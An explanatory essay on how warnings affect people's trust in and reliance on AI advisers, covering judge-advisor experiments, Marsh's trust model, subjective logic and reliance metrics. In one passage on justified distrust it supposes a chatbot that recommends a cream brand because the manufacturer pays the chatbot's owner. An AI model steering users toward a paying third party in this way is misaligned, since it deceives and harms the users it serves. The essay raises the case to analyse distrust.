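# Calibrated reliance on AI advisers: how warnings affect trust, distrust and mistrust

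## AI advice, reliance and what a warning is for

Calibrated reliance, or appropriate reliance, means following advice where it is likely to be better than one's own judgement and not following it elsewhere. Researchers first studied it in people who worked with automatic machinery, and they now study it in people who use AI advisers. These are systems that give a recommendation or an answer which a person is free to accept or reject. Examples are a chatbot that answers a question about a rash and a program that gives a loan officer a prediction about an applicant. Such systems are often right and sometimes wrong, and the wrong answers can look very much like the right ones. Their makers therefore attach warnings, such as small print under the chat window or a score that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. These warnings can make people more cautious without improving their decisions.

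The number of people in this position is large and growing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. A second Pew survey, in June, asked more detailed questions about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

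Suppose one of that quarter is a man with a round, itchy red patch on his forearm. He blames his new washing powder, and he has a tube of hydrocortisone, a mild steroid cream, in the bathroom cabinet. He describes the patch to a chatbot, which replies that it is probably ringworm, a fungal infection, and that he should buy an antifungal cream. If it is ringworm and he uses the steroid, the infection may well spread. If it is the washing powder and he buys the antifungal, he will spend a fortnight treating an infection he doesn't have while his shirts keep causing the rash.

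### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists study this situation in the laboratory with the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge" is the person who has to decide. The adviser was originally another person and is now often an AI model. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AI systems, is a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then they saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation and, to show that they had read the explanation, had to pick out the features it mentioned. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again.

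The first answer makes the design useful. Suppose the man with the rash had suspected ringworm all along. He would buy the antifungal cream and his decision would match the advice, but the advice would have changed nothing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers who record only whether the final answer agrees with the AI cannot tell this case from one in which somebody gave up their own view. If they record both answers, they can see who switched, and several formal measures of reliance start from that.

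*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. In twenty of them, participants gave an answer, received advice and then answered again. In everyday life, many people ask a chatbot before they have a view. Twenty of the 22 experiments studied novices, who presumably had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. An experienced dermatologist might behave quite differently.

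### Trust is one thing and reliance another

Reliance is the act of following the adviser, which an experimenter can observe, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, made this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. They define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act, but other factors can interfere at each step.

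People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on. Sometimes setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. A dermatologist who is confident in her own judgment could trust the chatbot and still go by what she sees on the arm.

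People may also rely on advice they don't trust, because they have nobody else to ask or can't afford anyone else. In the June Pew survey, 28% of adults used chatbots to get health information quickly and 22% because it cost little or nothing. Someone could use a chatbot for either reason without thinking highly of its answers.

Surveys about money seem to show the same gap. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup study in which 18% of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. No more than three in ten of all adults had even some confidence in AI's financial expertise. These figures don't prove that people use AI they don't trust, because everyone who used it could be among those with some confidence in it.

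People can ask for advice without relying on it. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 25% had used AI for their finances in some way. Only 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

A questionnaire about trust is not enough to show whether a warning works. A warning could lower people's opinion of a chatbot without changing their decisions, or change their decisions without changing their opinion. Even a change in decisions is hard to interpret without knowing which advice people stopped following.

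### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis define both errors this way. Ibrahim and colleagues use over-reliance somewhat more broadly, to also cover handing a system a task that one shouldn't have handed over at all.

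A weakness of the table is that it sorts decisions by how they turned out. Suppose the chatbot is right about rashes nine times in ten and the man, on his own, about half the time. He follows the advice, and this time the chatbot is wrong. In the table, his decision counts as over-reliance, even though it was sensible. Lee and See acknowledge that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though it will lead to some wrong outcomes.

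Other researchers think appropriate reliance takes more than following advice that is likely to be right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition that requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may get excellent results, but under this definition they are merely complying with it.

Both positions have merit. Accepting every answer may be the best policy for a person who can't tell good answers from bad ones, and it would be odd to call that a failing. But a person who accepts everything can never be more accurate than the adviser. To do better, they need some sign of which answers to doubt, and a warning could provide one.

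### From cockpits to chatbots

People made both errors in the table long before chatbots existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation, named them misuse (relying on a machine when one shouldn't) and disuse (rejecting what it can do). Lee and See open their review with examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

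A designer who knew only about the A320 would want people to trust machines less, while knowing only about the paper mills would suggest the opposite. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and they divide appropriateness into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that falls short of this "distrust", a milder sense than some other writers give the word. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

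If a chatbot is right about 85% of the time and a user believes this, her trust is well calibrated overall. But if she is 85% confident both in its answer about the boiling point of water and in its answer about an obscure tax rule, her trust has poor resolution, because it doesn't distinguish between answers that are more and less likely to be right.

Judge-advisor experiments with AI became common around 2020, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. Most used models that predict a label, which a person can accept or reject. Early chatbot studies used a similar format, asking people to judge whether statements were true or false. Ordinary chatbot use fits this format less well because advice arrives over several turns, and a single reply can correctly identify a fungal infection but give the wrong length of treatment. Lee and See had already urged caution about making machines into conversational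 partners, since people might attribute human characteristics to them and form false expectations.

Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that better models will make the problem go away. They argue that mistakes become rarer but also harder to spot, because the answers around them are so convincing.

### What a warning can do

A warning might lower a person's reliance on everything an AI adviser produces, lower it only for the bad answers, or prompt the person to check. The wording alone does not determine which of these happens. For example, the same sentence, "AI can make mistakes", appears under every answer, and a reader could take it as a reason to ignore the chatbot or as a reminder to double-check anything odd.

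Lowering reliance on all of an adviser's answers can do real harm when the adviser is usually right, even though it sounds safe. In a hypothetical example, a woman asks an adviser 100 questions and it gets 85 right. On her own she would get 60 right, and we assume she is equally accurate on the questions the adviser gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If she follows every answer, she gets 85 right.

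Now a warning makes her set aside 20 of the answers, regardless of their quality, and use her own judgment. She gets 68 right out of the 80 answers she still follows and 12 right out of the 20 she decides herself, so her score drops from 85 to 80. She now follows 12 wrong answers instead of 15, so her over-reliance has gone down, and researchers who looked only at wrong advice would report a success. But she also set aside 17 right answers.

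Suppose instead that the warning makes her set aside 20 answers, and that 10 of them are among the adviser's 15 mistakes. The other 10 are correct, because no warning of this kind will be perfect. She follows 80 answers, of which 75 are right, and answers 12 of the remaining 20 questions correctly herself, for a total of 87. She was as cautious as before, rejecting the same number of answers, but she got seven more questions right.

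In this example, the indiscriminate warning lowers the person's score because the adviser is more accurate than she is. If the adviser got only 40 out of 100 questions right, the warning would raise her score from 40 to 44, though she would do better still to stop asking it. If it got 95 right, the warning would lower her score by seven instead of five, so indiscriminate caution does more harm as advisers improve. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. Where following one bad answer could kill somebody and ignoring a good one wastes an afternoon, a general drop in reliance may be justified.

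This is why showing that a warning reduces reliance is not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues list disclaimers and extra clicks among the ways to slow people down and reduce their reliance on AI outputs. Less reliance may be what is needed, but the reduction could come from either row of the table.

Lee and See describe a loop in which people who don't trust a system don't use it, and so see little that could change their minds. A warning strong enough to drive people away would also keep them from learning, over time, what the adviser is good at. But Lee and See also cite evidence that people who expect a machine to be perfect may abandon it once they find that it isn't. A plain notice that mistakes happen could, in principle, protect reliance by preventing that disappointment.

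Older research suggests that more discriminating signals can work. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. In another, pilots used a partly reliable display that predicted aircraft movements. Knowing that it was imperfect helped them calibrate their trust and divide their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

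The pilots' knowledge was the same for every prediction, and it still helped, presumably because they could look at the raw data. The man with the rash has only his arm to look at, but he could compare it with photographs of ringworm or show it to a pharmacist. Either would probably serve him better than just trusting the chatbot less. But checking takes time, and a person who checked all 100 answers would get little out of having an adviser.

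## Trust, untrust, distrust and mistrust in computational models

A person who double-checks a chatbot's answers and a person who thinks its makers want to cheat her might both say they distrust it. But they expect different things, and the same warning is unlikely to suit both. Computer scientists had to separate such attitudes when they began to write programs that decide whether to depend on other programs. Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), was one of the earliest attempts. He later explained its model more simply in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of the open textbook *Trust Systems* (eCampusOntario, 2021).

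### Three kinds of trust on one scale

Marsh measures trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, and in his view trusting involves weighing up the other party, which somebody who trusts blindly no longer does. He includes −1 because people usually reach complete distrust by thinking carefully about their past dealings with someone. Zero is harder to interpret because Marsh, in his textbook, allows it to mean that a person has no information, feels ambivalent or has yet to decide.

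The model uses this scale for three kinds of trust. Basic trust is a person's overall readiness to trust, which comes from a lifetime of experience. General trust is how much she trusts one particular party, without any task in mind. Situational trust is how much she trusts that party to do a particular thing. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. When someone knows nothing about a new party, her general trust in it starts at the level of her basic trust, so two people who open the same chatbot for the first time may start with very different levels of trust in it.

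Situational trust is a product of three numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what a person stands to gain from an outcome, and importance is how much she wants it to happen. Marsh's textbook illustrates the difference with winning $10,000. The sum is the same for a billionaire and for someone with nothing in the bank, but it matters far more to the second person. Both range from 0 to 1 in the textbook. The thesis also allowed negative utility, but multiplying a negative utility by a negative trust gives a positive result, so someone would count as trusting a party she distrusted to do something that would hurt her.

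The estimate of general trust depends on memory and temperament. Marsh describes an optimist who goes by the best experience she can remember, a pessimist who goes by the worst, and a realist who takes the average. If all three have had the same four exchanges with a chatbot, scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the optimist's estimate is 0.9, the realist's is 0.7 and the pessimist's is 0.2. The one bad answer determines the pessimist's estimate but doesn't affect the optimist's.

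### How much trust is enough

The cooperation threshold is the amount of trust that a situation requires before a person acts on it. If her situational trust is above the threshold, she goes ahead, which in the case of an AI adviser means following the advice. Marsh's textbook calculates the threshold like this:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

Any result above 1 counts as 1, and any result below 0 counts as 0.

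In this example, a woman has used the same chatbot for months. Her estimated trust in it is 0.8, and she also rates its competence at 0.8. She asks it for a recipe and then what dose of a medicine to take. The numbers in this example are invented, but the calculation is Marsh's.

| | Recipe | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Importance | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perceived risk | 0.2 | 0.8 |
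| Situational trust | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 |
| Cooperation threshold | (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.125 | (0.8 ÷ 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Decision | Follows the advice | Does not follow it |

Her situational trust is higher for the dose than for the recipe because situational trust rises with importance, and the dose matters more to her. But the dose also requires far more trust, and she doesn't have enough.

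Importance appears in both formulas, so it cancels out when she compares the results. She follows the advice whenever utility × estimated trust × competence is greater than the perceived risk. For this chatbot the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.576. Her two decisions differ only because the recipe's risk is below that and the dose's risk is above it. In the model, reminding her how important her health is would therefore not change her decision. To do that, a warning would have to change her view of the risk or of the chatbot.

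The thesis has a different formula for the threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

Marsh had used the simpler version in papers from 1992 and 1993, but came to think that it gave trust too small a role. With the extra term, the threshold falls to 0.0625 for the recipe and 0.45 for the drug dose. The woman's situational trust of 0.648 now exceeds the threshold for the dose, so she takes it. She would follow this chatbot at any level of risk, because the risk cut-off is now 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.6, or about 1.15, and the highest risk in Marsh's tables is 1.

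The 1994 formula gives even stranger results when trust is negative. Suppose someone almost completely distrusts an adviser, at −0.9, and rates its competence at 0.4. The denominator is then −0.5. With a risk of 0.5, a utility of 0.9 and an importance of 1, the threshold is −1 and situational trust is −0.81. Since −0.81 is greater than −1, she follows the advice. Marsh marked thresholds of this kind as nonsensical in the thesis and suggested that the trust term might have to be removed again, and the textbook leaves it out.

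The textbook formula gives the more sensible answer about the drug dose. But a small change in the formula reversed the decision, so these numbers aren't reliable as measurements of what people feel. Marsh tested the model on simulated agents, and in his textbook he encourages readers to replace its functions with their own. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs a warning could change.

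Perceived competence is one of them. Marsh suggests that someone who has seen a party do similar tasks should average the results. If she has seen it do only other kinds of tasks, she should average those results and multiply by her general trust. Suppose the woman has never asked the chatbot about medicines, but it has scored 0.8 on recipes and her general trust is also 0.8. Its perceived competence on doses is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. She would rate it as fairly competent on doses because its recipes were good. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. She would be less likely to make this mistake with people, since she would probably ask a cook about the curry and a pharmacist about the medicine.

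Experience could correct her trust, but only if she notices when an answer is bad. In the simplest rule in Marsh's textbook, a good or bad experience raises or lowers trust by a tenth of the situation's importance, so a ruined curry would lower her trust from 0.8 to 0.75. But a wrong dose that does no obvious harm would count as a good experience and raise her trust.

### Untrust, distrust and mistrust

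The woman's trust in the chatbot's dosing advice is positive, yet she doesn't act on it. The thesis had no name for this state, which Marsh and Dibben (2005) called untrust in *Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust*. Untrust covers trust values between zero and the cooperation threshold. In *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the textbook, Marsh illustrates it with his partner Patricia, who trusts him and is happy to let him cook saag paneer. She wouldn't let him operate on her brain because she doesn't trust him enough for that, although she doesn't think he would try to hurt her.

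Distrust is the expectation that the other party will act against one's interests. It covers all trust values below zero in the textbook, but in the thesis a party counted as distrusted only when trust fell below a second, negative threshold.

Mistrust is a mistaken decision to trust or not to trust, so it can occur anywhere on the scale. Marsh and Dibben took the idea from "misinformation", which people often spread by mistake, and "disinformation", which is deliberate. In Marsh's retelling, Bob gives a letter containing money to Chuck, who steals the money. Bob's trust in Chuck is also mistrust, because it was a mistake. Bob then takes a dislike to Derek, who is entirely trustworthy, and refuses to give him a chance, which is both distrust and mistrust.

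In this vocabulary, "trust, but verify", a proverb that Ronald Reagan often used about nuclear disarmament, describes untrust. Marsh argues that somebody who has to verify doesn't have the trust she needs. He compares it to leaving the cinema every so often to check whether the babysitter is drinking the single malt. The woman who reads the leaflet in the medicine box before she takes the dose is also verifying.

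In these terms, a good warning reduces mistrust. If a person is about to act on a wrong answer, the warning should usually move her into untrust, so that she checks the answer or asks somebody else. Trying to persuade her that the chatbot is working against her is unnecessary and could backfire. In Marsh's model, people move from trust to distrust more easily than back, and trust that falls below the "limit of forgivability" never recovers. Marsh doesn't claim that human trust works exactly like this, but a user who has decided that a chatbot is out to deceive her is unlikely to keep checking whether its answers improve.

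A warning can also cause mistrust. If it stops a person from using a right answer, her decision not to trust that answer is a mistake. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the indiscriminate warning caused 17 such mistakes.

In the stories about Bob, it is easy to say when he is wrong about Chuck or Derek, because Chuck always behaves badly and Derek always behaves well. It is harder to say when someone is wrong about a chatbot that is right 85 times in 100, because a sensible decision to follow its advice can still turn out badly, as with the four outcomes earlier. Whether such a decision counts as mistrust depends on whether "mistake" means a poor judgment or a bad result. A person's judgment should be assessed on what she knew at the time. A warning should be assessed more on results, because its purpose is to tell her something she didn't know.

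Suppose a warning under every answer lowers both the woman's estimated trust and her view of the chatbot's competence from 0.8 to 0.6. Under the formulas, the cut-off for risk falls from 0.576 to 0.324. She still follows the recipe, which has a risk of 0.2, and still rejects the drug dose, but her decisions about risks between the two cut-offs change. If she had a rash and put the risk of buying the wrong cream at 0.4, she would have followed the chatbot before the warning but wouldn't afterwards. She would reject good advice about the rash as readily as bad advice, because the warning has made her sort answers by how much is at stake and not by how likely they are to be wrong. This gives some protection against disasters, but to reduce mistrust in both directions, a warning has to lower her view of the chatbot's competence on the particular answers, or at least the subjects, where it is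 weak.

### Honest errors and lies

Primiero and Kosolosky define these terms differently in *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness*. They judge individual messages rather than their senders, so someone can trust one message from a friend and not the next. Whether a receiver mistrusts or distrusts a message depends on why she thinks it is false. She mistrusts it if she thinks the sender made an honest error, and distrusts it if she thinks the sender is lying.

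Their example is a couple in London. Alice has to catch a train home to Brussels, and Bob tells her that it leaves at five. He looked at the timetable but has forgotten that it changes that day. He also tells her to take a cab to the station, although he knows that the Underground is faster, because he is in love with her and wants her to miss the train. Alice mistrusts what he says about the time, so she considers that the train might leave at another time. She distrusts what he says about the cab, so she concludes that the cab is not the best way to go.

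Mistrust leads Alice to stop accepting that the train leaves at five, without ruling out any other time. Distrust leads her to accept the opposite of what Bob told her. Primiero and Kosolosky compare mistrust to the phrase "alleged assassin", since an alleged assassin may or may not be an assassin, and distrust to "fake banknote", since a fake banknote is not a banknote. The responses also differ when a message is incomplete. If Bob gives a time without saying how he knows it, a mistrustful Alice checks the timetable, while a distrustful Alice disregards him. Similarly, a bank's server can let a customer who leaves a digit out of her birth date try again, and lock out somebody who seems to be attacking the system.

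Like Marsh and Dibben, Primiero and Kosolosky build on the difference between misinformation and disinformation, but they give "mistrust" an almost opposite meaning. Marsh and Dibben use the word when the person deciding whether to trust has made a mistake, while Primiero and Kosolosky use it when she thinks the sender has made one. When Alice spots Bob's error about the train, she mistrusts his message in Primiero and Kosolosky's sense but not in Marsh and Dibben's, because she has made no mistake herself.

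If an AI adviser's errors resemble Bob's error about the train, a warning on this account should help the user repair the answer rather than encourage her to believe the opposite. For example, a warning that the dosing figures may be older than the current guidance could prompt her to check the leaflet, and a warning that an answer gives no source could prompt her to ask for one.

That advice is sound because reversing a message works when the errors follow a pattern, whatever the sender's intentions. For example, the owner of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy can subtract two. On yes-or-no questions, if an adviser is right only 40% of the time, somebody who does the opposite of what it recommends will be right 60% of the time, regardless of what causes the errors. Reversing the advice of a clever liar who mostly tells the truth doesn't help. And when a question has many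 possible answers, such as what dose to give, ruling out one answer does very little to identify the right one.

Intentions matter more once Alice questions what Bob told her. If she asks an honest Bob whether he remembered the new timetable, he will probably realise his mistake, but if she asks a lying Bob whether the cab is really faster, he will lie again. Primiero and Kosolosky extend their account to machines by suggesting that a machine sends false information "intentionally" when its programmers designed it to, and unintentionally when it malfunctions. This definition fits a bank server more easily than a program that generates text.

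### Disbelief and lack of evidence

Marsh's single number has a weakness that he acknowledges. A user whose trust is zero might have tested a chatbot thoroughly and found it good and bad in equal measure, or she might never have heard of it. Audun Jøsang devised a way to keep these cases apart, which he called subjective logic. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, replaces the single probability of a claim with what he calls an opinion. An opinion includes separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1:

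belief + disbelief + uncertainty = 1

*Subjective Logic*, a set of tutorial slides (Jøsang, 2016), defines uncertainty narrowly, as "vacuity of evidence". A fourth number, the base rate, is how likely the claim would be if there were no evidence about it. The overall probability is the belief plus the base rate multiplied by the uncertainty. In Jøsang's example, belief is 0.4, disbelief is 0.2, uncertainty is 0.4 and the base rate is 0.9, which gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.76. Nearly half of that figure comes from the base rate. With the same evidence and a base rate of 0.1, the probability would be only 0.44. Somebody who already assumes that computers are usually right can therefore feel quite confident about an answer after seeing very little evidence.

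Belief, disbelief and uncertainty can be calculated by counting good and bad results. Belief is usually the number of good results divided by two more than the total number of results, disbelief is the same for bad results, and uncertainty is one minus the sum of the two. Suppose a user has checked eight of a chatbot's answers about medicines, and four were right and four were wrong. Her belief and disbelief that it will be right about medicines are both 0.4, and her uncertainty is 0.2. If she had checked 98 answers and 49 were right, belief and disbelief would both be 0.49 and uncertainty would be 0.02. If she had checked none, uncertainty would be 1. With a base rate of one half, the overall probability is 0.5 in all three cases. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, a 2014 paper on subjective logic, calls the difference between evenly balanced evidence and complete uncertainty fundamental.

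Warnings should reflect this difference. One might say "this chatbot got half of its dosing questions wrong in tests", and another "nobody has tested this chatbot on dosing". Someone who read either would be wise to check the dose before taking it. But the first gives her a reason to ask elsewhere in future, while the second gives her a reason to want the tests done. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes gives her neither reason.

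Subjective logic also has a rule for taking advice, called discounting. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains that the user multiplies the adviser's reported belief and disbelief by her own belief in the adviser, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Suppose her opinion of a chatbot is 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. The chatbot reports that an antifungal cream will clear her rash, with 0.9 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty. Her own belief in the cream is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, her disbelief is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and her uncertainty is 0.335. With a base rate of one half, the probability that the cream will work falls from 0.925 in the chatbot's report to about 0.80 in her own view.

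If she had complete disbelief in the chatbot, the same rule would leave her with no belief or disbelief about the cream, only uncertainty. Subjective logic here contradicts Primiero and Kosolosky, whose distrustful receiver concludes that the message is false. The discounting rule is safer for most advice, because advice from an unreliable adviser is not evidence about whether the cream will work. Primiero and Kosolosky's rule only makes sense when the receiver has good reason to think that this particular message is a lie.

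A drawback of the discounting rule is that it turns both her disbelief in the chatbot and her uncertainty about it into uncertainty about the cream. A chatbot she knows to be bad and one she knows nothing about would leave her equally unsure what to buy. Distinguishing disbelief from uncertainty helps her decide which adviser to use or test, but it helps her much less in judging the answer in front of her.

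These models also define the same terms differently. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, uses "distrust" to mean disbelief. That definition doesn't require anyone to expect harm, so the bad dosing record above would count as evidence for distrust, whereas Marsh and Dibben would usually treat it as a case of untrust.

### Distrust as a separate attitude

All of Marsh's states lie on one line, so a person who moves towards distrust must have less trust. Some psychologists think that a person can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, trace this idea to work on organisations by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies in 1998. On that account, trust depends on whether a person expects the other party to do good, and distrust on whether she expects it to do harm. A person who expects nothing good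 has low trust and lacks hope and confidence, while a person who expects harm has high distrust and becomes vigilant and wary. Someone with high trust and high distrust pursues the opportunities in a relationship while watching for its risks.

On this view, somebody who follows "trust, but verify" has a lot of trust and a lot of distrust. Marsh would say that she doesn't trust enough. The disagreement matters for warnings because Peters and Visser think that if designers merely lower trust, people will rely less on right and wrong answers alike. They think people need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the wrong ones. They therefore want designers to leave trust alone and encourage "healthy distrust", which means being critical of a system's outputs without being hostile to using the system.

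Several experiments suggest that distrust has effects of its own. Posten and Gino found that people remembered things better in a distrustful frame of mind than in a trusting or neutral one. In one of their studies, people in the trusting condition also accepted more misinformation. McKnight and colleagues studied websites that offered expert advice and found that a general disposition to distrust was a better predictor of whether people saw high risks than a disposition to trust. If these results carry over to chatbots, a warning that makes people suspicious could improve how they read an answer as well as change how often they reject it.

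Questionnaires also provide some evidence. The most common questionnaire about trust in automation has 12 statements, five of which are about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add up all 12, which assumes that distrust is the absence of trust. Peters and Visser report that Spain and colleagues tested this assumption with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers go together. The results supported treating trust and distrust as two related attitudes instead of one.

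This evidence is thin. Answers to negatively worded questions often cluster partly because of the wording, so two clusters don't prove that there are two attitudes. Peters and Visser themselves report that Vaske, who reviewed the research on organisations, complained that work on the two-attitude view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. Some of the studies that separated trust from distrust then attributed both to the same causes, and at least one attributed the same effects to both, so it is hard to see what the separation achieved.

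Marsh's single scale can also explain much of the behaviour that motivates the two-attitude view. One level of general trust and two levels of risk are enough to explain why the woman in the earlier example follows the recipe but checks the dose. The scale can't easily describe a person who relies on an answer and watches it closely at the same time, because anyone whose trust is above the threshold simply goes ahead.

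An experiment could help decide between Marsh's view and that of Peters and Visser. Suppose a new warning leads people to find more of a chatbot's errors. On Marsh's scale, it should do this by lowering their trust or raising the threshold. Peters and Visser think that trust might fall, stay the same or even rise, because people who can check an answer and find it correct have better grounds for relying on it. If trust stayed level or rose while people checked more answers of the same kind, at the same perceived risk, that would be hard to explain with a single scale. Under either view, a researcher who asked only about trust could miss the warning's benefit.

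### When distrust is justified

None of the warnings so far would help someone whose adviser works perfectly but serves another person's interests. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that estimates a person's future risk of illness and that independent agencies have certified against every kind of requirement. A health insurer then uses it to raise her premium or refuse to cover her. They argue that she could be justified in distrusting the program, because the insurer profits from an overestimate of her risk. They use "healthy distrust" for a justified and careful stance towards the way people use an AI system, whereas Peters and Visser use the same phrase to recommend caution about the system's outputs.

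The woman's distrust fits Marsh and Dibben's definition, since she expects another party, the insurer rather than the program, to act against her interests. This distinction helps with an objection that Paaßen and colleagues discuss. Some philosophers argue that genuine trust is possible only between persons, because only a person can betray someone, and it would be odd to feel betrayed by a car. If they are right, it is also a mistake to distrust a program as one distrusts a cheat, though not to distrust the company that runs it.

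The insurer's program doesn't give advice, because the woman can't reject her own score, but the same conflict can arise with an adviser. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a man with ringworm to use an antifungal cream, but recommends a brand whose manufacturer pays the chatbot's owner, when a cheaper cream would work just as well. Neither a notice that AI can make mistakes nor a figure for the chatbot's accuracy would help him, because nothing has gone wrong from the owner's point of view. He needs to know who is paying, so that he can accept the advice to use an antifungal cream and ignore the brand. This would be more useful to him than a general suspicion of the chatbot.

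Paaßen and colleagues would disagree with Marsh and Dibben about a company that has a motive to cheat but doesn't. Paaßen and colleagues think the insurer's incentive can justify the woman's distrust even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. Marsh and Dibben would count distrust of an honest insurer as mistrust, the same mistake Bob made with Derek. Her distrust can be justified by what she knows and still turn out to be misplaced.

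The distinction between justified and correct distrust also matters when the adviser isn't very good. Peters and Visser mention two attempts to deal with it. They count *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), among the works that treat enabling distrust as one use of an explanation. They also describe a report by Hoffman and colleagues, who think that people have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and justified and unjustified "mistrust". (For Marsh and Dibben, "justified mistrust" would be a contradiction, because mistrust in their sense is always a mistake. Peters and Visser use the word as a synonym for distrust.) The general idea is that distrust is warranted when it is based on something that actually makes the system unreliable.

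Two people ignore a chatbot's advice about income tax. One has disliked computers ever since she saw a film about killer robots. The other has read a warning that the chatbot's information is older than this year's tax rates. The advice is wrong, so neither has made a mistake in Marsh and Dibben's sense by ignoring it, but only the second person's reason is connected to the error. She has no reason to ignore the chatbot's advice about ringworm, and if the company updates the tax rates and removes the warning, she can start using it for her tax return, while the first person will go on ignoring it.

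## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

The two people who ignored the chatbot's tax advice made the same decision, so a researcher who saw only that decision couldn't tell which of them had a good reason. Over many decisions, the person who dislikes computers would reject right answers as often as wrong ones, while the other would mostly reject wrong ones. A good measure of reliance has to capture this difference, which the simplest measures fail to do.

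### Why trust ratings and agreement rates are not enough

One simple measure is a trust questionnaire. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people who checked facts with an AI system's help, compares how much participants trusted the system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. People who trusted the system less also used the underlying evidence more. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A low trust score could therefore come from someone who checks the advice and uses the good parts, or from someone who ignores all of it.

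Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar gap between ratings and decisions. In one experiment, participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, on a question the participant had confidently got right. Among participants who never learned the right answers, those with the previously helpful chatbot gave in 38% of the time and those with the consistently wrong one 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two groups rated their chatbots differently for deceptiveness and persuasiveness. A researcher who had only the ratings would probably have expected the decisions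 to differ too.

Two other simple measures are how often people agree with the AI and how often they change their answers after seeing its advice. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, eight reported agreement and eight reported changes of answer. Agreement includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Counting changed answers excludes those cases, but it combines changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong.

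Sixteen of the experiments reported how accurate people's final decisions were. Accuracy is more informative, but very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a hypothetical example that works like this. An AI answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and people follow half of its answers at random, so they get 50 right. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30 answers, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90 answers and reject 10 correct ones. In both cases they get 60 right, but the first group rejects 40 correct answers and the second follows all 30 of the AI's mistakes.

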